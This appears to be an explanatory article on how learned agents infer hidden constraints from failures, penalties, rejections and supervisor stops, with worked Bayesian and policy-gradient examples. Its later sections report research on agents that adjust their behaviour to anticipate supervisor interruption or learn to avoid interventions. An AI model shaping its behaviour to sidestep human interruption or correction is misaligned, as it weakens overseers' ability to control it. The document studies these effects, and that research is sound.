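# How learned agents handle constraints they cannot directly observe

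## What a hidden constraint is and what an agent can notice of it

A hidden constraint is an obstacle or rule that limits an agent's actions but does not show in its observations. An agent here means software, or a robot running it, that has learned from experience how to act. When it meets a hidden constraint, it gets only indirect negative feedback, which is evidence that an action went wrong without the reason why. For example, a robot with no camera pushes against a wall and doesn't move. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that calls a library function the way it saw it in its training data, and the call fails. The cause could be a typo, a flaky test or a new version of the library. Repeating the same call makes sense if the test is flaky, but not if the library has changed. Researchers study how much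 an agent can work out from such feedback and why agents so often keep doing what has just failed.

### An agent in a small grid

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment, everything outside the agent, then returns a new observation and a numerical reward. The agent is trained to maximize its total reward. The policy is the learned mapping from what the agent has observed to the probabilities of its next actions. An episode is one run of a task from start to end, after which the environment resets.

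In a simple example, an agent moves through a grid of four columns and three rows. It starts at S and earns a reward of 1 on reaching the goal G. It can step north, south, east or west, but each step has a one in ten chance of failing and leaving it where it was. It observes only the cell it stands in. In half of all episodes the grid is open. In a quarter of them, an invisible wall runs between the second and third columns through the bottom and middle rows (the low wall, drawn here). In the remaining quarter, the wall runs through the middle and top rows (the high wall).

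```
top       .   .     .   .
middle    .   .  |  .   .
bottom    S   .  |  .   G
```

The standard model for such tasks is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes an MDP as having a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, and the agent always knows which state it is in. In the grid, a step east from the second cell of the bottom row works nine times in ten in some episodes and never in others, so the state has to include the arrangement of the wall as well as the agent's cell. That makes 36 states (12 cells, each with three possible arrangements of the wall), but the agent receives only 12 different observations, so it cannot always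 tell from a single observation which state it is in.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP with two additions: a set of observations, and a function that gives the probability of each observation after each action and resulting state. The agent can then hold a belief, which is the probability, given the evidence so far, that a particular constraint holds. Kaelbling and colleagues define beliefs over all states at once and update them after every action a and observation o:

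b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Here b is the old belief, b′ the new one, T the transition function and O the observation function. The denominator only makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the agent tries to step east from the second cell of the bottom row but does not move. This was certain with a low wall and had a probability of 0.1 with a high wall or an open grid. The belief in a low wall therefore rises from 25% to 77%, while the open grid falls from 50% to 15% and the high wall from 25% to 8%. The agent also learns about a step it never tried, since the probability that a wall crosses the middle row rises from 50% to 85%.

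In this framework, every action can yield information as well as progress. Kaelbling and colleagues mention a robot that moves forward and learns from the crash that it is in a dead end. They assume a complete and correct model of the environment, but a learned agent does not receive the frequencies used in the calculation above. Any substitute it has for them comes from training and may be wrong for the current grid.

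### Four kinds of feedback

Hidden constraints differ in what the agent can notice when it meets one. The table shows four different constraints at the same place on the grid, the crossing from the second to the third column in the bottom row.

| Kind | What happens to the step east | What the agent observes |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | A wall stops it | The same cell as before |
| Penalty | It succeeds and costs 0.3 of reward | The expected cell and a lower reward, with no reason |
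| Replacement | A supervisor turns "east" into "north" | A cell the agent did not choose |
| Rejection | The environment checks it against a rule and refuses it | A refusal and the same cell as before |

An agent can notice an obstacle it cannot see when an action fails to produce the expected change. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents that sense only their own motion, so they can detect a wall only when a forward step moves them less than it should. A single failure is rarely conclusive. In the puzzle game that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues built, a key normally opens a chest four times in five, and every failure produces the same word, "nothing", whether the key has jammed or the lock has changed.

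A penalty reduces the agent's reward without stopping the action. The agent still ends up where it meant to go, and has to work out which of its recent actions caused the penalty. This is hard when violations are rare and one judgement covers a long stretch of behaviour. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) reports this problem in settings where the agent touched obstacles only briefly, and the researchers switched to collecting feedback on individual states there.

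Replacement means that something changes the action between the agent's choice and its execution. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, model the general case by adding to the MDP a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP, this equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy chooses a. The definition covers a human who interrupts, a filter on dangerous commands and a defective motor in a robot arm, and the agent may not be able to tell these apart.

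*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys constraints that designers impose deliberately. A safety check tests each action before it is taken and replaces an unverified one with a random safe action, the nearest safe action, or the output of a failsafe controller, which may come from a person. Designers can add a penalty each time the check steps in, so that the agent receives both the replacement and the penalty as signals. The check never passes an unsafe action but may block a safe one, so the agent meets the limit of what the check can verify, which may be some distance from the actual danger. The paper also describes masking, where the agent can pick only from actions that have already passed the check and therefore has no rejected choices to learn from.

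Rejection is common in text environments. *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents in simulated households with unstated rules, such as a ban on holding two objects at once. An invalid action returns "Nothing happened", almost the same message as a jammed key would. The two failures call for different responses, because a jammed key may turn on the next try, but a rejected action fails every time until the situation or the rule changes. An agent that has only the message cannot tell them apart at the first failure.

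Engineers use the term in an older and narrower sense. *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (2015) lists nine classes of constraint, one of which is hidden constraints. These are missing from the problem description and are discovered only when a simulation runs, with no measure of how close a design came to meeting them. Obstacles and rejections fit that description fairly well, but a penalty does not, because it has a size and the agent can incur it and continue.

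### Failures with other causes

An agent may also break a rule it was told. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small language-model agents repeated calls that had just failed, and an explicit instruction not to repeat them did not reduce the repetition. The instruction was in the model's input, so missing information cannot explain the repetition.

The task may also be impossible. If some walls ran through all three rows, no policy would reach G on those grids, and the agent should stop and report that. But an agent that had failed in two rows would still not know whether the third was open.

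An unclear goal is harder to tell apart from a hidden constraint. An agent that reaches G and gets no reward may have broken a rule on the way, or the designers may have wanted it to go somewhere else. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a hand-written reward can omit details, and that people find it hard to convey safety limits through feedback when those limits are conditional or seldom matter. A rule that the designers forgot to put into the reward is arguably both a hidden constraint and an unclear goal. One workable test is to imagine that the agent knows every obstacle and rule. If it still would not know what to aim for, the goal is unclear.

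### Two routes by which behaviour can change

The agent's prior strategy is the behaviour its policy favours before any failure, here walking straight east. Persistence is continuing with that strategy after failures. An agent can abandon the strategy in two ways.

Training changes an agent's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output, over many episodes. Within an episode, the weights stay fixed and the agent adapts through memory. In some networks, this memory is an internal state that carries over from step to step. In a language model, it is the context, the text that the model reads before each action. The software around the model, called the harness, adds the result of every action to the context. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, the next action depends on the instruction and on all the actions and observations so far. A policy without memory uses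 only the latest observation.

The blind navigation agents show how much the two routes can differ. One that Wijmans and colleagues trained in a single house always reached the goal there but never in a new house. Those trained across many houses succeeded in about 95% of episodes in unfamiliar houses, but in almost none without their memory. The routes also combine, because a network may learn in training how to adapt. Some of the models that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained learned a general habit, "after the default fails, try the other tool", and applied it within a game even to obstacles where they had hardly ever tried it.

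An agent with fixed weights and no memory cannot learn from a failed step. If it tries to move east and a hidden wall blocks it, it observes the same cell as before, so its policy gives the same action probabilities. If the policy always picks the same action in the same cell, the agent pushes against the wall until the episode ends. Kaelbling and colleagues note that policies of this type get trapped in loops. Randomness helps somewhat. A policy that steps north from that cell one time in ten, and otherwise east, takes ten tries on average to choose north, but the probability of choosing north stays the same however many times the agent hits the wall.

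### Four questions to ask of an experiment

Experiments on hidden constraints measure different things, and it is easy to take a good result on one for a good result on all. Four questions keep them apart:

1. Does the agent avoid the failed action?
2. Does it avoid new actions that fall under the same rule?
3. Does its internal state encode the constraint?
4. Does it respect a rule it has inferred?

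On the grid with the low wall, an agent that fails to move east in the bottom row might move up one row and try east again. It avoids the step that failed but hits the same wall. An agent that goes from the bottom row directly to the top avoids both blocked steps. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) similarly distinguishes a rule that bans a particular action outright from one that bans actions wherever the situation has certain features. The first is a special case of the second. A single failure is compatible with either rule, so a test that only repeats the original situation cannot show which one the agent has learned.

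Good behaviour does not show that the agent represents the constraint either. If training contained only low walls, the agent would learn to go over the top every time. It would never touch a wall, and its memory would hold no trace of one. On a grid with a high wall, the same agent would climb to the top row and get stuck there, even though the bottom row was open.

Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019), in *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, studied this difference with 27 objects that their agent knew only by number. Mass, charge and size, with three values each, fixed the outcomes of six experiments, and the agent earned a reward for each correct prediction. It could succeed by memorising which predictions had paid off for which object, or by forming internal variables that did the work of mass, charge and size. Agents with identifiable variables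 did noticeably better when they had to extend their knowledge to new cases. (This is not partial observability in the strict sense, since the object's number settles every outcome. What the agent lacks is the structure behind the numbers.)

Researchers often test what an internal state encodes with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from the network's activity. A probe on the blind navigation agents distinguished collisions from other steps with 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, since a policy can encode the wall and still push east. Some designs need no probe because they represent the constraint explicitly. In *Active Causal Structure Learning with Latent Variables* (2024), an agent that has hit a barrier learns a hidden variable for it. When that variable is probably on, the expected value of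 stepping forward drops and the agent begins to step aside.

An agent that is able to break a rule may infer it correctly and still break it. Suppose we replace the low wall, which the agent could not cross, with a penalty of 0.3 on each of the two crossings it blocked, in the bottom and middle rows. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and we ignore bad luck. Only the top row is free of the penalty, but the detour through it takes four more steps than the direct route, which reduces the reward by an extra 0.4. An agent that predicts the penalty perfectly will therefore cross in the bottom row and take the penalty, which is the correct choice under this reward. If the designers meant the penalty as a prohibition, better inference will not help them. They have to raise the penalty above 0.4 or make both crossings impossible.

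## How much repeated failure reveals about a hidden constraint

How much an agent can learn from a failed action depends on how often its actions fail for no lasting reason. In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' key-and-chest game, this can be calculated exactly. The agent has a key and a second tool, such as a hammer, and every failure looks the same to it. If the lock is ordinary, the key opens it 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. If the lock has changed, the key never works and the hammer always does.

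### The belief after k failures

Let v be the probability that the lock has changed, before the agent tries anything. Let e be the probability that the key jams in an ordinary lock, which is 0.2 here. If the lock has changed, k failures in a row are certain. If it is ordinary, they have a probability of e^k, because each jam is independent of the others. Bayes' rule, which also underlies the belief update in the grid, weights each explanation by the probability it gives to the failures. The belief that the lock has changed is then:

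b(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) e^k)

For v = 0.05, the belief after one failure is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or 21%. It rises to 57% after a second failure and 87% after a third.

The effect of each failure is easier to see in odds, the probability of a changed lock divided by the probability of an ordinary one. The odds start at 1 to 19. Each failure multiplies them by 1/e, which is 5 when the key jams one time in five, raising them to 5 to 19, then 25 to 19, then 125 to 19. If the key jammed half the time, each failure would only double the odds.

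### The threshold for a last attempt

Suppose the agent has one try left. The key works if the lock is ordinary and the key doesn't jam, which has a probability of (1 − b)(1 − e). The hammer works if the lock has changed, which has a probability of b. The hammer is the better choice when b > (1 − b)(1 − e), which rearranges to:

b > (1 − e) / (2 − e)

For e = 0.2 the threshold is 0.44, which is below one half because the key can fail even in an ordinary lock. After one failure, the key would work 63% of the time and the hammer 21%, so the agent should try the key again. After two failures, the key would work 35% of the time and the hammer 57%, so the agent should switch to the hammer.

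Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues limited the number of moves to control which attempt would be the agent's last. An agent needs k + 4 moves to pick up both tools, fail k times, try once more and leave the room, so a limit of k + 4 makes the try after k failures the last one.

The number of failures needed varies a lot with v and e. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used the values in the first two rows below. The other three rows are variants, with figures calculated from the two formulas rather than measured in experiments.

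| v | e | Threshold | Belief one failure earlier | Belief when switching pays | Failures needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 44% | 21% | 57% | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 44% | 30% | 68% | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 44% | 38% | 76% | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 33% | 30% | 46% | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 50% | 5% | 100% | 1 |

Repeating a familiar action is warranted only while it is still the better choice given the evidence so far. A third try with the key is a mistake if one lock in twenty has changed, but correct if one in a thousand has. Whether a try succeeds doesn't show whether it was warranted. We also can't conclude that an agent is stubborn from a count of its repeated failed actions unless we know roughly what v and e are.

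Agents also make the opposite mistake of not retrying after a temporary error. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested how language models respond when a tool call (a request to a program such as a search function or a file editor) fails. The right response to a temporary error was to repeat the call, but five of six open models did so in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. *ComplexMCP* (2026) reports that models tend to abandon whole tasks after temporary tool errors.

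### When more tries remain

An agent usually has more than one try left, a case covered by the mathematics of search. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes a searcher who looks for an object in a set of boxes and may overlook it even in the right box. For each box, let p be the current probability that the object is there, q the chance that one look finds it if it is there, and t the time a look takes. To minimize the expected search time, the searcher should always look next in the box with the highest pq/t.

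We can treat the key and the hammer as two such boxes, with p = 1 − b and q = 0.8 for the key, and p = b and q = 1 for the hammer. If both take the same time, the comparison is the same as for a last attempt, so switching at the threshold of 0.44 also opens the chest fastest on average when tries are unlimited. If the hammer takes twice as long to use, the agent should wait for a third failure before switching (again by arithmetic). If the hammer fails, the lock must be ordinary, so the agent should return to the key.

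If the agent has a fixed number of tries and no reason to hurry, the order matters less. If it has failed once and has two tries left, it opens the chest 84% of the time by using each tool once, in either order, and 76% of the time by using the key twice. It can therefore try the key again without lowering its chance of success, as long as it keeps one try for the hammer.

An attempt can also be worth making for the information it gives. Suppose v = 0.03 and the key has failed twice, so the belief is 43.6%, just below the threshold. If the agent has only one attempt left, the key is slightly better, with a 45.1% chance of opening the chest. But if the chest locks itself again after this attempt, and the agent gets one more try and a reward for each opening, the hammer is better, with 1.32 expected openings compared with 1.25 for the key. Trying the hammer shows the agent which lock it is,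 and therefore which tool to use next, while a failure with the key would leave it uncertain.

*Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) gives a general account of the value of information for an agent that repeatedly chooses between options whose rewards drift over time and are observed with noise. An option's value is its expected reward plus an exploration bonus, the value of the information gained by choosing it. Piray proves that the bonus never falls when rewards drift faster and never rises when observations get noisier. Both make the agent more uncertain, but faster drift gives it more to learn, while noise makes each observation less useful. In a test where the options differed mainly in noise, two standard methods that explore more when they are more uncertain did worse than an agent that never explored.

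### Explanations that failures alone cannot separate

The game has only two explanations for a failure, bad luck and a changed lock. Suppose we add a third, a latch on the chest that the agent must lift before using the key. If the initial probabilities are 4% for a changed lock, 1% for a latch and 95% for an ordinary lock, then after three failures with the key they are 69% for the changed lock, 17% for the latch and 13% for bad luck. More failures with the key would make bad luck even less likely, but they wouldn't help the agent distinguish the changed lock from the latch. Both make the key fail every time, so the changed lock would stay four times as likely as the latch.

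To distinguish the changed lock from the latch, the agent has to try an action that would have different results in each case. If the hammer also fails, the agent can rule out the changed lock, which leaves a calculated probability of 57% for the latch and 43% for bad luck. So when several constraints could be responsible, the agent learns more by varying its action than by repeating it.

An agent that doesn't keep track of the order of its steps may never consider the latch. If it sometimes happens to lift the latch first, the key will work only some of the time, and the agent may conclude that the key is unreliable. *Synchronizing to the Environment*, an early theoretical paper, shows more generally that regularities an observer misses look random to it.

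The formula also holds only if the failures are independent. If a server is down for an hour, ten failed requests within a minute are hardly more informative than one. An agent that multiplies its odds by five after each failure will soon be almost certain that something has changed permanently. It would learn more by waiting before it tries again.

Sometimes an action that seems to have failed has worked. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies tool calls that take effect but return an error or a timeout. Repeating one of these can place a second order or send a second message. The paper proposes software that checks whether the intended result already exists and allows a retry only if it doesn't. Tools can also fail without an error message. *When Tools Fail* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, includes tools that return corrupted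 data, either once or persistently. An agent that doesn't notice the corruption won't count it as a failure.

### What a more informative message adds

A message helps to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than under another. Suppose that when the key fails in a changed lock, nine in ten failures return "wrong shape" and the rest return "stuck". When the key jams in an ordinary lock, the proportions are reversed. With v = 0.05, a single "wrong shape" raises the belief that the lock has changed to 70%, enough to switch at once. A single "stuck" lowers it to 3%, even though the key has just failed. If every failure returned only "nothing", the belief would be 21%.

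Woo and colleagues sort tool errors by how the agent should respond. After a temporary error, such as an overloaded server, the agent should repeat the call if doing so is safe. If the error message shows which value is wrong, the agent should correct that value. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. For a fourth group, which includes missing files, the right response depends on the context.

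In practice, a message that gives the true cause can make things worse. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, made tool calls fail in seven ways and varied the error text. They tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, which could act only by calling the tools provided. When the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a missing field, the text hardly mattered. Recovery stayed within four percentage points of the rate for a bare "Operation failed." The agent could see its own call and work out what was wrong with it. The text mattered a great deal when the cause lay outside the call, as these recovery rates show:

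| Cause of failure | "Operation failed." | Cause stated | Cause and a step that names no tool | Cause and a step that names the right tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired login | 61% | 82% | 45% | 84% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 28% | 53% |
| Rate limit | 59% | 5% | 6% | 88% |

For the expired login, the step that named no tool was a terminal command, and the agents had no terminal. Most of the agents that failed to recover stopped, although they had a tool that could log them in. More oddly, agents that knew only that a rate-limited call had failed often tried again, and it worked, while those that knew they had hit a rate limit mostly gave up. This is partly due to the design, because Xu and Wu let the repeated call succeed immediately. A real rate limit might have blocked it, and stopping is a standard response to one. The agents seem to have understood the cause quite well, but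 not that they were free to try again.

Advice on how to recover has mixed results as well. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared it with a neutral reminder in agents working on a private copy of GitLab, a platform for software projects. In the main experiment, advice changed the success rate by −8.33, 0.00 and +1.06 percentage points in three comparisons, but missing results leave the last two inconclusive. In a later experiment, a revised set of instructions led to 161 successes in 192 planned runs, compared with 142 for neutral feedback. More text in an error message therefore does not necessarily improve recovery.

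### Where a constraint lies

In the chest game the agent knows which action failed. A person who stops a robot gives it less to go on, because the stop may come well before the danger. The robot then has to infer where the danger is. In an early study of this problem, Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the probability that a supervisor stops an agent in state s while it follows policy π:

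P(stop | s, π) = 1 − exp(−α E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s, π])

Here c is the danger of taking an action in a state, and the agent has to learn it. The sum runs over the states and actions that follow if the agent continues with its policy, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to danger further ahead. A larger α or γ describes a more cautious supervisor, who steps in earlier.

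With α = 1 and γ = 0.8, a single hazard with a danger of 1 gives a 63% chance of a stop when the agent is on the hazard, 47% when it is two steps away and 28% when it is five steps away. With γ = 0.98, the chance at five steps rises to about 60%. A stop is therefore evidence of danger somewhere along the route the agent was about to take, and the place where it stopped may be safe.

The agent can narrow this down by combining many stops with the occasions when nobody stopped it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible danger function c:

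P(c | data) ∝ P(c) × Π P(stop | s, π, c) × Π (1 − P(stop | s, π, c))

The first product covers the stops and the second covers the safe occasions. As an example, suppose there is one hazard, and it is equally likely to be one step or four steps ahead. A stop raises the probability of the nearer position to 62%. If the agent then takes a route that passes the nearer position but turns off before the further one, and no stop comes, the probability falls to 42%. (These are arithmetic examples, using the same α and γ.)

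There are far too many possible danger functions to check one by one. Poletti and colleagues described each state and action with features taken from the agent's own network, and had the agent learn how dangerous each feature is. The agent can then apply what it learns in one place to similar places. They estimated these danger values with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which explores possible values at random and spends more time on those that fit the data well.

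The method was tested in Safety Gym, a simulated environment, with one goal and five fixed hazards. An agent first learned to reach the goal without regard to hazards, then received 100 rounds of feedback from a simulated supervisor, with ten judgements in each. It then collected about five times as much reward as the best of three agents trained only to reach the goal, even though one of those had eleven times as much goal training. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the other agents received no information about the hazards. The simulated supervisor also followed exactly the formula that the learner assumed, so the experiment shows that the inference works when the model of the supervisor is correct.

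Poletti and colleagues tested whether people behave like the model by showing 100 volunteers nine videos of an agent and asking whether and when they would stop it. They plotted the stopping times for four of the videos. For three, the median time was close to the model's prediction for at least one value of γ, but for the fourth no value fitted well. A poster about the work, *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback* (Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin, 2023), describes the fit as reasonably good. That seems fair for the typical volunteer, but the researchers compared several values of γ with the answers, whereas a robot would have to know beforehand how cautious its supervisor is.

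Even an agent that can perfectly predict when its supervisor will stop it may not know what to do instead. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) show that this depends on which actions the supervisor stops. If it stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids all stops. If it stops only one bad action in one state, a great many policies do, including useless ones. In their example, a supervisor stops a spacecraft that descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. Their solution is to keep the agent close to its prior strategy wherever the stops leave it a choice. Some persistence is useful here because the prior strategy contains information about the task that the stops don't provide.

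### When the agent knows neither v nor e

These calculations assume that the agent knows v and e, which real agents don't. A mistake about v matters less than one might expect. Each failure multiplies the odds that the lock has changed by 1/e, so with e = 0.2, an agent whose starting odds are five times too low switches only one failure too late. A mistake about e is more serious because it affects the update after every failure. With v = 0.05, an agent that takes e to be 0.2 when it is really 0.5 switches after two failures instead of four. At that point it puts the probability that the lock has changed at 57%, when the correct figure is 17%.

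An agent that is unsure about e should usually try the key more times before switching than one that is confident e is low. Suppose it considers 0.2 and 0.5 equally likely. It should switch after three failures instead of two, because each failure is also evidence that the key is unreliable. If the lock is ordinary, three failures raise the probability that e is 0.5 from 50% to 94%. These figures are also calculated. Failures on one chest can't show both whether its lock has changed and how often the key jams, so the agent needs experience of other chests. Cases where the key fails and later works on the same chest show how common jams are. Chests that only the hammer opens show how common changed locks are. An agent that gives up on the key after its first failure never sees it work later, so it can't learn how common jams are. The same problem arises with constraints that no longer exist.

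In *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, Piray and Daw (2021) built a model that learns from experience both how noisy observations are and how fast the environment changes, and showed that its estimate of each affects its estimate of the other. If an agent underestimates noise, it has to attribute the variation in its results to change. The model in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* treats any increase in noise as faster change when its ability to track noise is removed.

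In Piray's later simulations, an agent that couldn't adjust its estimate of noise explored the noisiest options 2.6 times as often as one that estimated both noise and change properly, even though it had least to learn from those options. In the chest game, a similar agent would mistake jams for changed locks and switch too early, while one that couldn't recognise change would treat the failures as bad luck and keep turning the key. The comparison is loose because Piray's rewards drift gradually, whereas a lock changes all at once.

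An agent can learn good estimates from training if the training resembles the situations it will meet. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models on millions of games in which a scripted player switched with probability b(k). Before any reinforcement learning, these models assigned the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly the correct beliefs for v = 0.05. The models never received v or e as numbers, but the test games followed the same frequencies as the training games.

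A model trained on ordinary text has no such guarantee. The same researchers described the game to OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, and told it that the right tool fails about 20% of the time, but not how often the rules change. After one failure, the final version of the model switched 74% of the time where its training strongly favoured the familiar tool, and 95% where it favoured it only weakly. With e = 0.2 and one attempt left, switching after one failure is right only if v is above about 14%. So the model behaved as if changed rules were fairly common, although its switching may also reflect a weak preference for the familiar tool from the start.

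## Learning from penalties, rejections and overridden actions during training

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms turn each failure into a number and use it to make the preceding action less likely. They don't keep a separate belief for each possible cause of the failure, as an agent that followed Bayes' rule would. An agent can learn to avoid a wall this way without representing walls, but how fast it learns depends heavily on how strongly it favoured the action initially.

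### What one penalty changes

Many policies give each action a score, called a logit, and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy according to the advantage A, which is the reward an action led to minus the reward the agent expected. In the simplest case the logits can be adjusted directly. After the agent has taken action a, an update with step size η is:

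zₐ ← zₐ + ηA(1 − pₐ)

zᵢ ← zᵢ − ηA pᵢ, for every other action i

Suppose an agent takes the most probable of three actions and runs into a hidden constraint, with an advantage of −1 and a step size of 1. The table shows the result for a policy that strongly favours that action and for one that only slightly favours it.

| Policy | Penalised action | Likelier alternative | Other alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
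| Confident, before | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Confident, after | 0.884 | 0.094 | 0.022 |
| Undecided, before | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Undecided, after | 0.318 | 0.425 | 0.256 |

The same penalty lowers the favourite's probability by 0.18 in the undecided policy and by less than 0.02 in the confident one. The confident policy changes less because the favourite's logit falls by 1 − pₐ, which is 0.1 for the confident policy and 0.5 for the undecided one, and because the softmax is flatter near certainty, so a given change in a logit has less effect there. If the confident agent keeps taking the penalised action, its probability falls to 0.86, 0.83, 0.79, 0.72 and 0.61 over the next five penalties, and drops below one half only with the seventh. With two actions and a starting probability of 0.99, falling below one half takes a little over fifty penalties.

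Most of the freed probability goes to the alternative that was already more likely, even though the failure gives no reason to prefer it. In the confident policy, that alternative receives 87% of the freed probability, because each alternative's logit rises in proportion to its own probability. If the constraint requires the third action, the agent has hardly moved towards it.

The advantage, A, can also shrink to nearly zero when an agent takes the penalised action so often that it comes to expect the penalty. The penalty then changes almost nothing, and the agent has to try something else by chance to learn much. If the confident policy takes its second action, which it does only 8% of the time, and gets an advantage of +1, the probability of its favourite action falls from 0.90 to 0.62 in a single update, about 17 times the effect of one penalty. Outcome-reward training of language models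 also depends on which alternatives the model happens to try.

### When something replaces the action

An agent that receives a penalty has still carried out the action it chose. In 2021, Langlois and Everitt asked what common algorithms learn when the chosen action is replaced with another. They model this as a modified-action Markov decision process, which is an MDP with an added function, P_A, that describes the replacement.

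Many algorithms learn a value Q(s, a), the total discounted reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. They update it towards R + γQ(s′, a′), where R is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount. The algorithms differ in which next action a′ they use. This choice affects the best policy in a modified-action MDP, but not in an ordinary MDP.

| Objective | Next action in the update | Algorithm tested | Response to the replacement |
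|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | None, since it scores whole policies by their reward | Evolution strategies | Full |
| Bellman optimality | The one with the highest value | Q-learning | None |
| Virtual policy value | One drawn from the agent's own policy | Virtual Sarsa | None |
| Empirical policy value | The one actually executed | Empirical Sarsa | Only to replacements at later steps |

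Reward maximisation responds to action replacement because policies are compared only by their reward, which replacement affects. The equations for Bellman optimality and the virtual policy value don't contain P_A, so their solution is the best policy for an environment without replacement. The empirical policy value accounts for replacement of the agent's future actions, but the present action is chosen as if it were certain to take effect. Its equations sometimes have no solution.

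Langlois and Everitt showed that whether an algorithm responds to replacements does not depend on whether it is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but ends up with the same policy as Q-learning, which is off-policy. An explanation from 2017 had held that on-policy algorithms respond to replacements and off-policy algorithms do not.

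Experiments compared four algorithms in two small gridworlds, with 15 runs each. In one, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but random actions then replace many of the actions it chooses. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it. In the other gridworld, a supervisor may interrupt the agent. The Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents behaved as if no interruption could happen, while the other two changed their behaviour because one might. A designer would probably want an agent that avoids the whisky but doesn't change its behaviour to account for interruptions, and none of the four algorithms produced one.

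In a third environment, a supervisor overrode the choice with the highest nominal reward. After ten million steps, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa still made that choice with a probability above 99% in all 100 runs, although it yielded little reward. Both algorithms converge to this policy, so more training would not have helped. Langlois and Everitt consider these two agents arguably preferable here because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

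### Which action gets the credit

These results assume that the agent can observe which action was executed and that the update credits that action. The outcome changes if the update instead credits the action the agent intended.

This example uses the open grid again, with a discount of 0.9 and no random failures. In the second cell of the bottom row, the agent has learned that moving east is worth 0.9, because the goal is two steps away, and that moving north is worth 0.729, because that route takes four steps. A supervisor now starts replacing east with north in this cell.

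If the update credits the executed action, each attempt to go east updates the value of north. East is never executed there, so its value stays at 0.9 and the agent goes on choosing it. (The proof that Q-learning converges requires the agent to execute every action in every state again and again, which this supervisor prevents. An agent supervised from the start would keep whatever value it had for east before training.)

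If the update credits the intended action, east, the agent records the result of going north as the result of going east, and the value of east falls to 0.729. For the algorithm, the replacement is now part of the environment. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning would then learn to avoid the whisky, but only if the replacement depends on what the policy does in the current state, not on the policy as a whole.

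The difference matters more when designers add a penalty for each intervention. With a penalty of 0.1, crediting the intended action lowers east's value to 0.629, and the agent switches to north. Crediting the executed action lowers north's value to 0.629 instead and leaves east's at 0.9, so the agent becomes even less inclined to choose the action the supervisor wants. These values follow from the update rule, not from an experiment. Whether an agent learns from being overridden can therefore depend on which action is credited, a choice unrelated to the constraint.

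Researchers have since also studied what agents learn when they are trained to avoid interventions. One such agent, the spacecraft of Pronovost and colleagues, never landed.

### Penalties compared with masks

Designers who know which actions are invalid can mask them instead of penalising them. A mask replaces the logit of each invalid action with a very large negative number, so its probability is practically zero. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compared the two approaches in a simple strategy game. The agent had to send a worker to collect resources, and it selected a unit by naming its square on the map. Usually only two squares held a unit it could use, so larger maps offered many more invalid choices. The study tested penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and averaged each result over four runs.

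| Map | Chance of selecting a usable unit at random | Best score with a penalty | Score with a mask | Score of the masked agent without its mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40 | 40 | 34 |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 0.5 | 40 | 26 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 1 | 40 | 17 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.3% | 0.5 | 40 | 17 |

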